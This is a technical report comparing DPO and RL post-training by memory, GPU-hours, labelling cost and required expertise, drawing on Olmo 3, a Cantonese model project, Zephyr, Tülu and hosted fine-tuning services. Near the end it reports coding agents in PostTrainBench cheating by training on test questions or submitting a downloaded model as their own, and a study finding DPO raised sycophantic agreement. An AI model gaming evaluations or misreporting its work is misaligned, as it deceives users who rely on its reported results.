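A common estimate of memory allows 16 bytes for each parameter that training changes. The parameter takes 2 bytes and its gradient another 2. The optimiser, which updates the parameters, keeps a more precise copy (4 bytes) and two running averages (8 bytes in total). A frozen parameter needs only 2 bytes. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs 112 GB to train and 14 GB if frozen. The table assumes that every network is this size.

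| Method | Trained | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | policy, critic | reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy | reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| DPO | policy | reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | policy | none | 112 GB |
| ORPO or SimPO | policy | none | 112 GB |
| GRPO with a checker and no KL penalty | policy | none | 112 GB |

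Zeng and colleagues attribute DPO's lower memory use to the missing reward network. By this estimate, though, the reward model accounts for only 14 GB of the 126 GB difference between PPO and DPO, and the critic accounts for the other 112 GB. GRPO has no critic, so DPO's memory advantage over GRPO is only the 14 GB taken up by the frozen reward model.

LoRA lowers all of these figures. The 7 billion original parameters are frozen and take up 14 GB, and an adapter with 40 million parameters adds 0.64 GB. The same network with its adapter switched off can serve as the reference model. DPO therefore needs about 15 GB, and GRPO with a separate reward model needs about 29 GB.

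The estimate leaves out activations, the intermediate results kept for calculating gradients, and these can decide whether a run fits in memory. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) adapted a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters to Cantonese. By the rule above, DPO on this model needs about 540 GB, but sixteen GPUs with 1,504 GB between them ran out of memory because tokens went to the experts unevenly and some GPUs filled up before others. The run needed 32 GPUs, which the team got on a day when its shared university cluster was unusually free. Memory use peaked while the reference model was running with the optimiser's data still loaded, so calculating the reference probabilities beforehand might have helped.

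RL also needs memory for generation. The generator holds its own copy of the policy, unless it shares one with the trainer, and a cache with an entry for every token written so far. In a model built like Llama 3 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 MB per token, so 64 simultaneous rollouts of 10,000 tokens fill 84 GB. A team with less memory can generate fewer rollouts at once, but the run then takes longer. In one RL attempt, Cheng and colleagues reserved 75% of each GPU's memory for generation, and the run failed after two steps because the program ran out of memory.

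### GPU-hours for Olmo 3

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) provides the most detailed public accounts, with measurements of every training stage of the Olmo 3 models. The table gives Nvidia H100 GPU-hours for the final runs.

| Model | DPO | RL, trainer | RL, generator | RL, total | RL ÷ DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct 7B | 225 | 472 | 3,305 | 3,777 | 17 |
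| Instruct 32B | 775 | 2,853 | 2,853 | 5,706 | 7 |
| Think 7B | 286 | 4,880 | 4,880 | 9,760 | 34 |
| Think 32B | 661 | 27,400 | 68,500 | 95,900 | 145 |

At Li's assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the DPO runs cost about $700 to $2,300, and the RL runs cost $11,000 to $288,000.

RL on the 7-billion-parameter Think model took more GPU-hours than RL on an Instruct model more than four times its size, so model size doesn't explain the pattern. Because the Think models reason at length, their rollouts averaged over 10,000 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. These models also trained for more steps. The RL trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens for the 32-billion-parameter Think model and 0.56 billion for the Instruct model of the same size. DPO cost about the same for both.

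Generation is slow because the model needs a separate pass through the network for each token, whereas the trainer can process all the tokens of a finished response together. As a result, Olmo's trainer GPUs were idle about 75% of the time while they waited for responses, even after considerable engineering work that included software to run generation and training at the same time. If the 75% applies to the 32-billion-parameter Think model, its trainers were idle for about 20,500 GPU-hours, 31 times as many as its whole DPO run used. Adding generators helps only up to a point, because it doesn't shorten the wait for the longest responses.

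The gap in energy use is even wider because RL's generator GPUs drew about 600 watts each, while DPO's GPUs drew between 272 and 361. RL on the largest Think model used almost 200 times as much energy as DPO.

These ratios compare training stages that did different jobs. Olmo's RL stage started from the DPO-trained model, used mostly checkable tasks, and produced gains in instruction following that DPO had not. The length of the RL run also depended partly on budget, and a shorter run would have given a smaller ratio.

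The DPO column also omits the GPU-hours used to generate the preference pairs. Morrison and colleagues count data generation separately, at about 4.9 million GPU-hours on a supercomputer with AMD chips. That total also includes generating SFT data and filtering RL prompts, and an hour on these chips is not equivalent to an hour on an H100. But even if DPO's pairs accounted for only 1% of the total, they would have taken 25 times as many GPU-hours as the four final DPO runs together. However, a team can reuse a finished preference dataset in every later run and share it with other teams. Each RL run has to generate its own rollouts, because they become outdated as the policy changes.

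### Smaller projects

The Cantonese project is closer to what a small team might attempt. The table gives GPU-hours for each stage of training on Nvidia GPUs.

| Stage | 8B | 30B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47 | 107 |
| DPO | 14 | 115 |
| RLVR on school arithmetic | 11 | 33 |
| RLVR on six kinds of task | 430 | 1,223 |
| Failed RLVR attempts | | 775 |

RLVR took 1,697 GPU-hours in all, or 2,472 with the failed attempts, against 283 for SFT and DPO together. (An appendix gives 327 for all the earlier stages, including continued pretraining, but the figures for the separate stages don't add up to that.)

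RL can cost less than DPO, as the first RLVR stage on the 8-billion-parameter model did. That stage generated 19,200 rollouts of at most 4,096 tokens each. The second stage generated four times as many, with a limit of 16,384 tokens each, and used 39 times as many GPU-hours. Generation took 37% of the time in the first stage and 81% in the second. RL may therefore be affordable for teaching a format or a simple skill with short answers, but long reasoning makes it expensive.

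Cheng and colleagues also measured how well the later stages, DPO and RLVR, repaired both models after SFT had badly damaged them. On the smaller model, DPO raised the average score on a set of Cantonese and English benchmarks by 10.2 points using 14 GPU-hours, and RLVR added 3.6 points using 441. On the larger model, DPO added 2.3 points using 115 GPU-hours, and RLVR added 9.0 points using 1,256. DPO did so well on the smaller model because that model left out its reasoning in 64.5% of responses, an obvious fault that preference pairs could easily correct. The larger model seldom made that mistake. RLVR also taught both models to reason consistently in Cantonese, which the benchmarks don't measure.

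Li compared RL with DPO and SFT on school mathematics, using very small models. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO took 4 minutes on one GPU, while RL took 183 minutes on two. RL therefore took 46 times as long and used about 90 times as many GPU-hours, but scored slightly lower. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO took 20 minutes and SFT took 14, each on one GPU, while RL took 84 minutes on two. RL used about eight times as many GPU-hours as DPO and scored nine points higher. The additional 2.5 GPU-hours would cost about $7.50.

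The ratios are a poor guide to larger models. RL on the 1.5-billion-parameter model took less than half as long as on the 0.5-billion one, so something other than model size must have affected the time, perhaps response length or the software. SFT times were just as uneven, at 12 minutes for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 330 minutes for the 7-billion one, even though the larger run used LoRA.

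Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, used one H100 for DPO and up to four for GRPO. Their models were trained to read two accounts of the same subject and extract the statements on which the accounts agree or conflict, as well as those that appear in only one. They estimate that training for three passes through the data takes 11 hours with SFT, 32.6 hours with DPO and about 80 hours with GRPO. GRPO used two to four GPUs, depending on the task, so it needed about 160 to 320 GPU-hours, or about 5 to 10 times as many as DPO.

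The computation each method needs largely explains the measured ratio of 3.0 between DPO and SFT. Calculating gradients takes roughly twice as much work as running a model forward, so SFT needs three units of work for one response, one for the forward pass and two for the gradients. DPO needs six units for its two responses and two more to run them through the reference model. The expected ratio is therefore 8/3, or about 2.7. Storing the reference probabilities would reduce it to 2 for later passes through the data.

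In this project, the cheapest method also performed best. The table shows how well Qwen 3 8B extracted conflicting and overlapping statements, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both missed statements and false positives lower the score.

| Method | Conflicts | Overlaps | GPU-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best result from prompting | 22.7 | 40.7 | none |
| SFT | 50.8 | 60.0 | 11 |
| DPO | 18.6 | 46.3 | 33 |
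| GRPO | 39.5 | 55.6 | 160–320 |

The researchers had a correct answer for every training example, so SFT could imitate it. For DPO they also needed wrong answers, which they took from a weaker model or made by changing a few items in the correct ones. Comparing correct and wrong answers gave the model little new information. A team in this position has no reason to spend money on DPO or RL before it has tried SFT.

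### How many attempts a team can afford

A low cost per run matters most during development, when a team doesn't yet know which data and settings will work. According to *Olmo 3*, a full sweep over learning rates for DPO took about 18 hours, so the developers could start the runs one day and pick the best the next. On a cluster of 256 GPUs working at the same efficiency, the final DPO run of the 32-billion-parameter Think model would take less than three hours, while the model's RL stage would take more than two weeks.

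Morrison and colleagues also counted the GPU-hours spent on development, which includes searches for good settings, comparisons of different recipes and failed runs.

| Stage | Final runs | Development | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,947 | 65,322 | 97.1% |
| RL | 115,142 | 1,297,488 | 91.8% |

The development time for DPO was enough for about 134 additional runs of the average final size, and the development time for RL was enough for about 45. Many of the trials were probably smaller, so the actual number of trials for each method may be higher.

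The team probably tried more things with DPO in part because each trial took little compute. But the development share also depends on how many choices a stage leaves open. The stage in which the developers continued pretraining on selected data had an even higher development share, 97.5%, though its final runs used over 30 times as many GPU-hours as DPO's.

Counting development also narrows the difference in compute. Olmo's final RL runs used 59 times as many GPU-hours as its final DPO runs, but the ratio falls to 21 when development is included. A team that budgeted only for the final DPO runs would have underestimated the total by a factor of 35.

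Runs that each use little compute can still add up to a large total. Ahrabian and colleagues spent 86,000 GPU-hours on direct methods, more than the total for DPO on Olmo 3. By contrast, Li's 100 runs comparing DPO with its alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters took 30 GPU-hours, while nine RL runs on models a third of that size took 54. Li's whole study, with about 230 training runs and their evaluation, cost around $705.

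DPO needs some of these trials because its results depend heavily on the learning rate. However, the best score from many trials tends to overstate how good that setting is. If ten settings are equally good and each benchmark score has a standard error of one point, the highest score will be about 1.5 points above the true value on average. A team that runs dozens of DPO trials should therefore retest the best setting on data it did not use for the selection.

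With RL, a single mistake can use up much of the budget. Cheng and colleagues needed four attempts at the second RLVR stage on their larger model, and the three failures cost nearly seven times as much as the DPO run. The first attempt looked successful for 115 steps. Its validation reward reached 0.492, higher than in any later attempt, while the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell by 82%. Correcting for the mismatch between generator and trainer stabilised the second attempt, but entropy still fell by 54%. The successful fourth run used a lower learning rate and a looser upper limit on PPO-style clipping, which lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster.

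The same team had so little computing power that it ran no sweeps over DPO settings, but a second DPO run might have been worthwhile. The team had used only pairs in which the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one. After DPO, the share of benchmark answers that followed the instruction to reply with a single letter fell from 70% to 10%. The team already had scores for all the candidate responses, so it could have chosen new pairs and retrained the smaller model in another 14 GPU-hours.

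Faster training doesn't speed up evaluation. Hossain and Karmaker needed 6 to 12 hours on one GPU to test a model on each of their four tasks, about as long as an SFT run. In Li's study, testing a small model often took as long as training it. Because DPO's training logs are a poor indicator of quality, a team can't save much time by testing less.

### What preference labels cost

Human labels can cost far more than the computing time for DPO. Lambert's estimate for preference data in early RLHF projects starts at $100,000, which would pay for the DPO run of Olmo's largest Think model 50 times at $3 per GPU-hour.

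If a comparison takes three minutes and a labeller costs $20 an hour, each label costs $1, and the 12,204 pairs that Cheng and colleagues used for their smaller model would cost about $12,000. Training on them took 14 GPU-hours, or about $42. RLHF needs the same labels to train its reward model, so choosing DPO doesn't reduce the labelling cost. Preference labels are usually cheaper than example responses for SFT, as Zeng and colleagues note, because choosing between two answers is quicker than writing a good one.

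Cheng and colleagues couldn't afford human labels, so they used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash as a judge. The model they were training wrote four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, and Gemini scored every response on five scales, including completeness and the quality of the Cantonese. The team used a formula to combine most of these scores with the response's length and a check on its language, and kept a pair only if the two responses differed clearly. This took 243,400 judgements for each model and left 12,204 pairs for the smaller one and 14,679 for the larger, or between 17 and 20 judgements per pair. At a tenth of a cent per judgement, the labels for each model would cost $243, a small fraction of the price of human labels but almost six times the cost of the smaller model's DPO run.

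The 115 GPU-hours for DPO don't include generating the candidate responses. The reasoning alone in the larger model's responses averaged 1,123 tokens, or about 273 million in total, while the successful second RLVR run on that model generated about 213 million tokens. DPO therefore required at least as much generated text as this RL run. Each candidate token probably took much less GPU time, because a program that only generates text can keep its GPUs busy and no trainer has to wait for it.

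A team can avoid fees for a judge by using a published reward model. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) sampled five responses to each prompt, scored them with an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. A team using this method pays only for computing time, but the labels are no better than the reward model, which somebody else had to train.

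RLVR needs no preference labels, but someone has to write the checkers, and a count of GPU-hours doesn't include that work. Cheng and colleagues started from an English dataset with 48 kinds of checkable instruction, such as writing a given number of paragraphs. To adapt it to Cantonese, they kept 22 unchanged, rewrote 17, dropped 9 that made sense only for the Latin alphabet, and added 13 new ones, including rules about rhyme and four-character idioms.

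### Choosing which data to use

A team can also save money by using less data, but finding the best data costs money too. Selecting prompts by preference variance, as Guo and colleagues did, requires sampling and scoring several responses to every prompt. If a team already has labelled pairs, this can easily cost more than the DPO training it saves. The method makes more sense before a team pays people to label data, because labelling is the larger expense. Random selection did about as well in the online DPO tests by Oh and colleagues, so a team should also compare any selection method with a random sample of the same size.

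Sun and colleagues keep all the pairs and change how much each one counts. In the dataset they examined, most pairs had a reward margin close to zero, so the two responses were hard to tell apart. Their method, γ-PO, sets a larger target margin for pairs the policy already separates clearly and a smaller one for near ties, which limits the effect of doubtful labels. It improved results on chat benchmarks by 4.4% on average and added little training time. It makes better use of existing labels but doesn't reduce the number the team has to buy.

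Selection can save more in RL, where every useless prompt wastes a group of rollouts. Before their second RLVR stage, Cheng and colleagues had the larger model attempt 13,225 problems, most of them eight times. It never solved 28.0% of them and always solved 18.4%. Dropping both groups reduced the rollouts needed for training by 46.4%. But the test took about 97,000 rollouts, and the successful run that followed used 57,600. Without the filter, that run would have needed about 50,000 more to include as many useful problems, so for a single run the test used more rollouts than it saved. The test becomes worthwhile when a team reuses the results, as this one did for repeated training attempts and, with a looser filter, for the smaller model.

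## Who has adopted direct methods, and do they need reinforcement-learning expertise?

Open laboratories adopted DPO within months of working settings first being published, and several still use it as a short stage before RL. The leading recipes of 2026 rely mainly on RL and distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. A small team can run DPO on modest hardware by copying a published recipe. There is little evidence on whether such a team does better with DPO than with RL.

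### The first recipes that worked

When Rafailov and colleagues released the first DPO paper in May 2023, many open groups were still struggling to reproduce RLHF. DPO looked like an easy alternative because it added only four to six lines of code to an existing training program, according to *RLHF progress*, a late-2023 post on Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. But people didn't find data and settings that worked until that autumn, Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training.

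The breakthrough was Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters that Hugging Face released in October 2023. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, describe three steps:

1. **SFT.** They started from Mistral 7B and a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The first version of the model made capitalisation errors and told users that it had no personal experiences when they asked how to clean a car. The team corrected the capitalisation, filtered out such responses and kept about 200,000 dialogues.
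2. **Preference pairs.** They used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts with four responses each, all rated by GPT-4. The highest-rated response became the chosen one. The rejected one was a random pick from the other three, which kept the pairs varied and made some of them harder to tell apart.
3. **DPO.** They trained for three passes through the pairs with a β of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 0.0000005, a fortieth of the rate they used for SFT.

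The Zephyr team's experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100 GPUs. Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers from 1 to 10. Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with RLHF, scored 6.86. GPT-4 had also rated Zephyr's training data, so the benchmark favoured a model trained to match GPT-4's ratings. Zephyr was much weaker than commercial models at mathematics and code, and the team did not try to make it safe.

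The low learning rate seems to be an important part of what earlier attempts missed. Interconnects gives the usual default in machine learning as 0.0003, which is 600 times higher.

A month later, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Zephyr's settings to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The result, Tülu 2, was the first stable demonstration of DPO at 70 billion parameters. Lambert, who worked on both Zephyr and Tülu 2, reports that the first run at that size succeeded. It took about a week on a 512-core TPU system that Google provided for free.

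The table shows scores before and after DPO. TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

| Model | AlpacaEval | TydiQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9 → 85.1 | 46.4 → 44.5 | 54.7 → 56.3 |
| 13B | 78.9 → 89.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 61.5 → 61.6 |
| 70B | 86.6 → 95.1 | 53.6 → 35.8 | 73.8 → 72.1 |

Training was stable at every model size, but the average score fell at 70 billion parameters because the drop on TydiQA outweighed the gain in chat. A team that tested only chat would have missed the drop.

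PPO could produce similar chat scores at the time. Xwin-LM, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, scored 95.6 on AlpacaEval, slightly higher than Tülu 2. But Xwin-LM's developers published few details, while anybody could copy Zephyr's data, code and settings. Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* credits the success of Zephyr and Tülu 2 to data and a search over settings rather than to the optimiser.

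The developers of Starling, another 7-billion-parameter model, saw no significant improvement from DPO in a preliminary test and chose an online RL method instead. They suspected that their starting model had already learned what it could from a different kind of offline preference training.

The people who made DPO work already had experience with RL. The Zephyr team included Leandro von Werra, lead author of Hugging Face's TRL library for training language models with RL. Their success shows that experts could turn DPO into a recipe others could reuse, but not that non-experts could have found that recipe themselves.

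### Adoption by larger laboratories, and the return of RL

Meta is a prominent adopter of DPO, which it used to train Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024) reports that DPO needed less computation than PPO for large models and performed better. Meta ran six rounds of post-training. In each round, it used a reward model to pick the best of several sampled responses for SFT, then applied DPO. Meta therefore avoided RL but still had to build a reward model.

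Llama 3 can read up to 128,000 tokens, but Meta used only short texts for DPO. This didn't hurt the model's performance on long documents if the SFT model already handled them well, possibly because DPO takes fewer update steps than SFT. A team can therefore leave long documents, which are tedious for people to judge, out of its preference data.

*Tulu 3* (November 2024) combined the two approaches, using DPO for general preferences and PPO for problems with checkable answers. The team preferred DPO for general preferences because it let them run more experiments. A DPO run took 4 hours on one machine, while a PPO run took 28 hours on two.

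All of these were open models. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), the closed laboratories used many stages of RLHF in 2024. In late 2023 Lambert had not heard of any commercial model trained with DPO, and he knew of at least one company that had tried it and decided against it.

DeepSeek R1's release in January 2025 changed the open recipes too, making large-scale RL on checkable problems the main source of improvement. The table combines recipes from Lambert's lecture, the survey by Lambert and Timbers, and *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small model.

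| Date | Model | Main stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Zephyr | SFT, DPO |
| November 2023 | Tülu 2 | SFT, DPO |
| July 2024 | Llama 3 | six rounds of response selection, SFT and DPO |
| November 2024 | Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | SFT, RL, SFT, RL |
| July 2025 | SmolLM 3 | SFT, DPO on reasoning |
| November 2025 | Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| November 2025 | LFM2 | length-normalised DPO, RLVR |
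| December 2025 | Nemotron 3 | includes DPO combined with a second preference loss |
| January 2026 | MiMo Flash v2 | SFT, specialist teachers, distillation |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | SFT, three stages of RL |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | more than ten specialist teachers, distillation |
| November 2026 | Limite 1B | distillation, DPO, alternating RL and SFT |

Several of the 2026 recipes use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Developers first train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and code, each with SFT and then RL. These specialists become the teachers for a single student model. The student writes its own responses, the relevant teacher supplies the probability it would have given each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Lambert and Timbers give three reasons for the change: RL on many kinds of task at once eventually improves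 one skill at the expense of another, separate teams can train the specialists cheaply and in parallel, and researchers had learned much more about this type of distillation.

This final stage doesn't need preference pairs or a reward model, but it doesn't reduce the need for RL expertise, because each teacher has its own RL run. None of the 2026 recipes that Lambert and Timbers outline includes a DPO stage, but the outlines are brief, and the specialists' training could have included one.

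DPO is now used mainly as a short stage in smaller open projects. For Limite 1B, this stage consisted of 140 updates on 128 pairs each, or about 18,000 pairs. The RL that followed became unstable, partly because of a high learning rate, and the developers stabilised it by alternating RL with SFT and averaging the weights of different versions. *Olmo 3* notes that most recent projects on reasoning models had skipped preference training, with SmolLM 3 as an exception. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, also says that teams often skip preference training when a program can check the answers.

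Lambert helped to build Zephyr, Tülu and Olmo, and so has good reason to favour DPO, but thinks it leads to a good model rather than the best one. Lambert says DPO works well in recipes like Olmo's, where the training data comes from many different teacher models, but that most laboratories now have the engineers to use methods that can produce better models.

### How many teams use it?

The recipes above are evidence of what well-staffed open laboratories considered worth doing, but they provide little evidence about small teams, most of which never publish a recipe. Lambert (2024) predicted in *Life after DPO*, a Stanford lecture, that DPO's simplicity would make DPO-trained models more numerous than any other kind. That may well have come true for a time, but it is hard to verify. TRL download counts don't show which training method people use, because the library has trainers for SFT,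 DPO and GRPO. Counting public models by their labels gives a weekend experiment the same weight as a model with millions of users.

### What a user has to supply and decide

OpenAI has offered both DPO and RL in one fine-tuning service. For DPO, customers provide prompts with pairs of responses, according to OpenAI's guide to the method. For RL, as OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains, they provide a grader, a program that scores every response the model generates. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the technical reference for the service, lists four settings for a DPO job: batch size, β, learning rate and the number of passes through the data. It lists seven for an RL job, including how much computation to use and how often to evaluate the model.

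A team that runs TRL on its own machines has more to decide, particularly for GRPO.

| | DPO in TRL | GRPO in TRL |
|---|---|---|
| Data | prompts with a chosen and a rejected response | prompts |
| Source of the training signal | the labels in the data | a reward function or reward model |
| Main settings | learning rate, β, batch size, number of passes | the same, plus rollouts per prompt, maximum length and sampling temperature |
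| Text generation during training | none | required, usually with separate software |

The extra settings matter because each can cause one of the RL failures described earlier, such as truncated rollouts or a mismatch between the generator and the trainer. But RL isn't harder in every respect. A software company probably already has tests for its code and can use them as a grader, whereas to use DPO it would have to collect good and bad programs and pair them up. For tone or style, judging which of two responses is better is usually easier than writing a program that scores them.

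Writing a grader also doesn't guarantee that a model will start to learn from RL. *What Broke & Why* describes a model that was supposed to use a search tool but wrote malformed queries. Every rollout failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat. A short round of SFT on a few hundred correct examples solved the problem, because some attempts then passed while others failed. Somebody who didn't know that GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group might have spent days changing the learning rate.

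DPO has fewer settings, but copying them from another project is risky. The table shows values from several recipes. The SmolLM 3 and OLMo 2 values come from *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of preference datasets that took them from the models' own papers.

| Model | Learning rate, in millionths | β | Loss averages over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.5 | 0.1 | no |
| Llama 3 | 10 | 0.1 | no |
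| SmolLM 3 3B | 0.5 | 5 | yes |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1 | 5 | yes |
| OLMo 2 1B | 2.5 | 0.5 | yes |
| Limite 1B | 3 | 5 | yes |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 20. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the developers of OLMo 2 started from the Tülu 3 recipe for Llama 3.1 and found that their own models needed much higher rates.

The values of β are even easier to misread. If the loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens, a β of 5 acts like an ordinary β of 0.1 on a 50-token response and 0.01 on a 500-token response. A user who copied a β of 5 into standard DPO would hold the policy so close to the reference model that training would hardly change it.

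A badly chosen β can spoil a model's responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on the preferences of people with different values, using a β of 0.05. In one experiment, the model ended its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself. Raising β to 0.2 solved the problem, but somebody had to read the responses to notice the fault and know which setting to change.

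### Hosted services

A hosted service runs the training program and GPUs for its customers, which should help teams without specialists. In 2025, OpenAI opened RL fine-tuning of its reasoning model o4-mini to outside developers (VentureBeat, *You can now fine-tune your enterprise's own version of OpenAI's o4-mini*).

OpenAI is now closing its whole fine-tuning platform, for DPO as well as RL, on the schedule given in its *Deprecations*. Organisations that had never used the platform lost access on 7 May 2026. Those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

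Models that customers have already fine-tuned will work only until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI has set 23 October 2026 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, about a year and a half after the original model came out. Unlike a team that trains an open model and keeps the weights, these customers can't move their models elsewhere, but they can reuse their preference pairs or grader.

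In April 2026, shortly before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft (2026) moved in the other direction by extending RL fine-tuning of o4-mini in its Foundry service to more than a dozen regions at lower prices per token. It also let customers use three models from the GPT-4.1 family as graders, so a customer could describe a good response in words instead of writing a program to recognise one. The same announcement included a guide to designing graders and avoiding common mistakes. A managed service runs the RL training, but the customer still has to define what counts as a good response, and RL will train the model to exploit any gap in that definition.

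### Evidence from small teams

Evidence on teams without RL expertise consists mostly of individual projects. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), researchers trained OPT-350M, a very small model, on a GPU from Google's Colab service. They used LoRA to fit DPO into the GPU's memory and could run only one pass through the data, compared with two for SFT. The project shows that DPO can run on hardware that almost anyone can rent. Because the two methods had different amounts of training, the results can't establish how well DPO performs relative to SFT.

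Siri, in *From Base to Reasoning Model*, describes how the company Pluralis ran a full post-training pipeline on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a single machine and open recipes. This is a company's account of its own work, and its staff were not beginners. The Cantonese project described earlier is more informative because the same team used both methods with little computing power. RL on the larger model failed three times before it worked, and badly chosen preference pairs hurt the DPO stage.

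None of these projects compared similar teams using DPO and RL with the same task and budget. They show that small teams can complete a DPO run. How often such teams fail is unknown, since people rarely write up failed projects, and so is whether the same people could have managed GRPO with a good library.

RL has also become easier since 2023, when the alternative to DPO was building a PPO pipeline from scratch. Teams can now train without a critic, choose from many maintained libraries and start from complete published recipes such as Ai2's.

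### Coding agents

A team might also leave the work to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs by itself. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving agents a pretrained model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agents were not told which method to use and could freely search the web, gather data and run experiments.

The best agent's models averaged 23.2% across the benchmarks, while the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.1%. The official versions were trained with far larger budgets, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone. An agent could still beat the official version on a narrow target. One agent brought Google's Gemma 3 4B to 89% on a test of calling software functions, compared with 67% for the official version.

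Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, or by downloading an existing instruction-tuned model and submitting it as their own work. A user who couldn't read the agent's code would have seen only an excellent score. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Teaching AI to Improve AI*, which presents the research, it is unclear whether current agents can take over post-training. Newer agents are probably better at the task, but they still need to be tested on questions they cannot see.

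These results are also weak evidence about RL in particular. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Agent^2 RL-Bench* that agents can do well on most existing benchmarks of this kind with SFT alone. They built six tasks of increasing difficulty to test whether an agent can design and run a complete RL pipeline. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can judge what a particular group of users would prefer, which is the usual reason for choosing DPO.

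### Preference data and evaluation

Someone has to decide what the preference data should teach, no matter who or what runs the training. The Olmo 3 developers drew the 200,000 prompts for their Think models from 21 sources. Because generating long reasoning takes a lot of compute, they first compared mixtures of prompts using short answers, then generated reasoning only for the three best. They tried several dataset sizes and learning rates because stopping at the right point mattered a great deal. They also tested each promising version and read its responses.

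The Olmo 3 Instruct models trained on a different set of pairs. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter version wrongly sided with users more than twice as often after DPO on these pairs as before it, and the rate stayed high after RL. The increase depended on how the developers had built the pairs. Half of the main data paired a stronger model's response with a weaker one's, as the Think data did, and GPT-4.1 had judged the responses in the other half. Training only on the judged half led to less of this behaviour than training only on the stronger-weaker pairs. The pairs looked harmless, so reading them would probably not have revealed the problem, and a test of mathematics or general chat would not have revealed it either.

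This kind of work is also the largest expense in a serious project. In Interconnects' *The state of post training 2025*, Lambert estimates that Tülu 3 cost more than a million dollars even though the team bought no human data. Much of the expense in post-training comes from generating, cleaning and checking synthetic data. A team that chooses DPO doesn't have to learn how to run RL, but it still needs people who can build a dataset, design tests for the behaviour they care about, and recognise a bad response.
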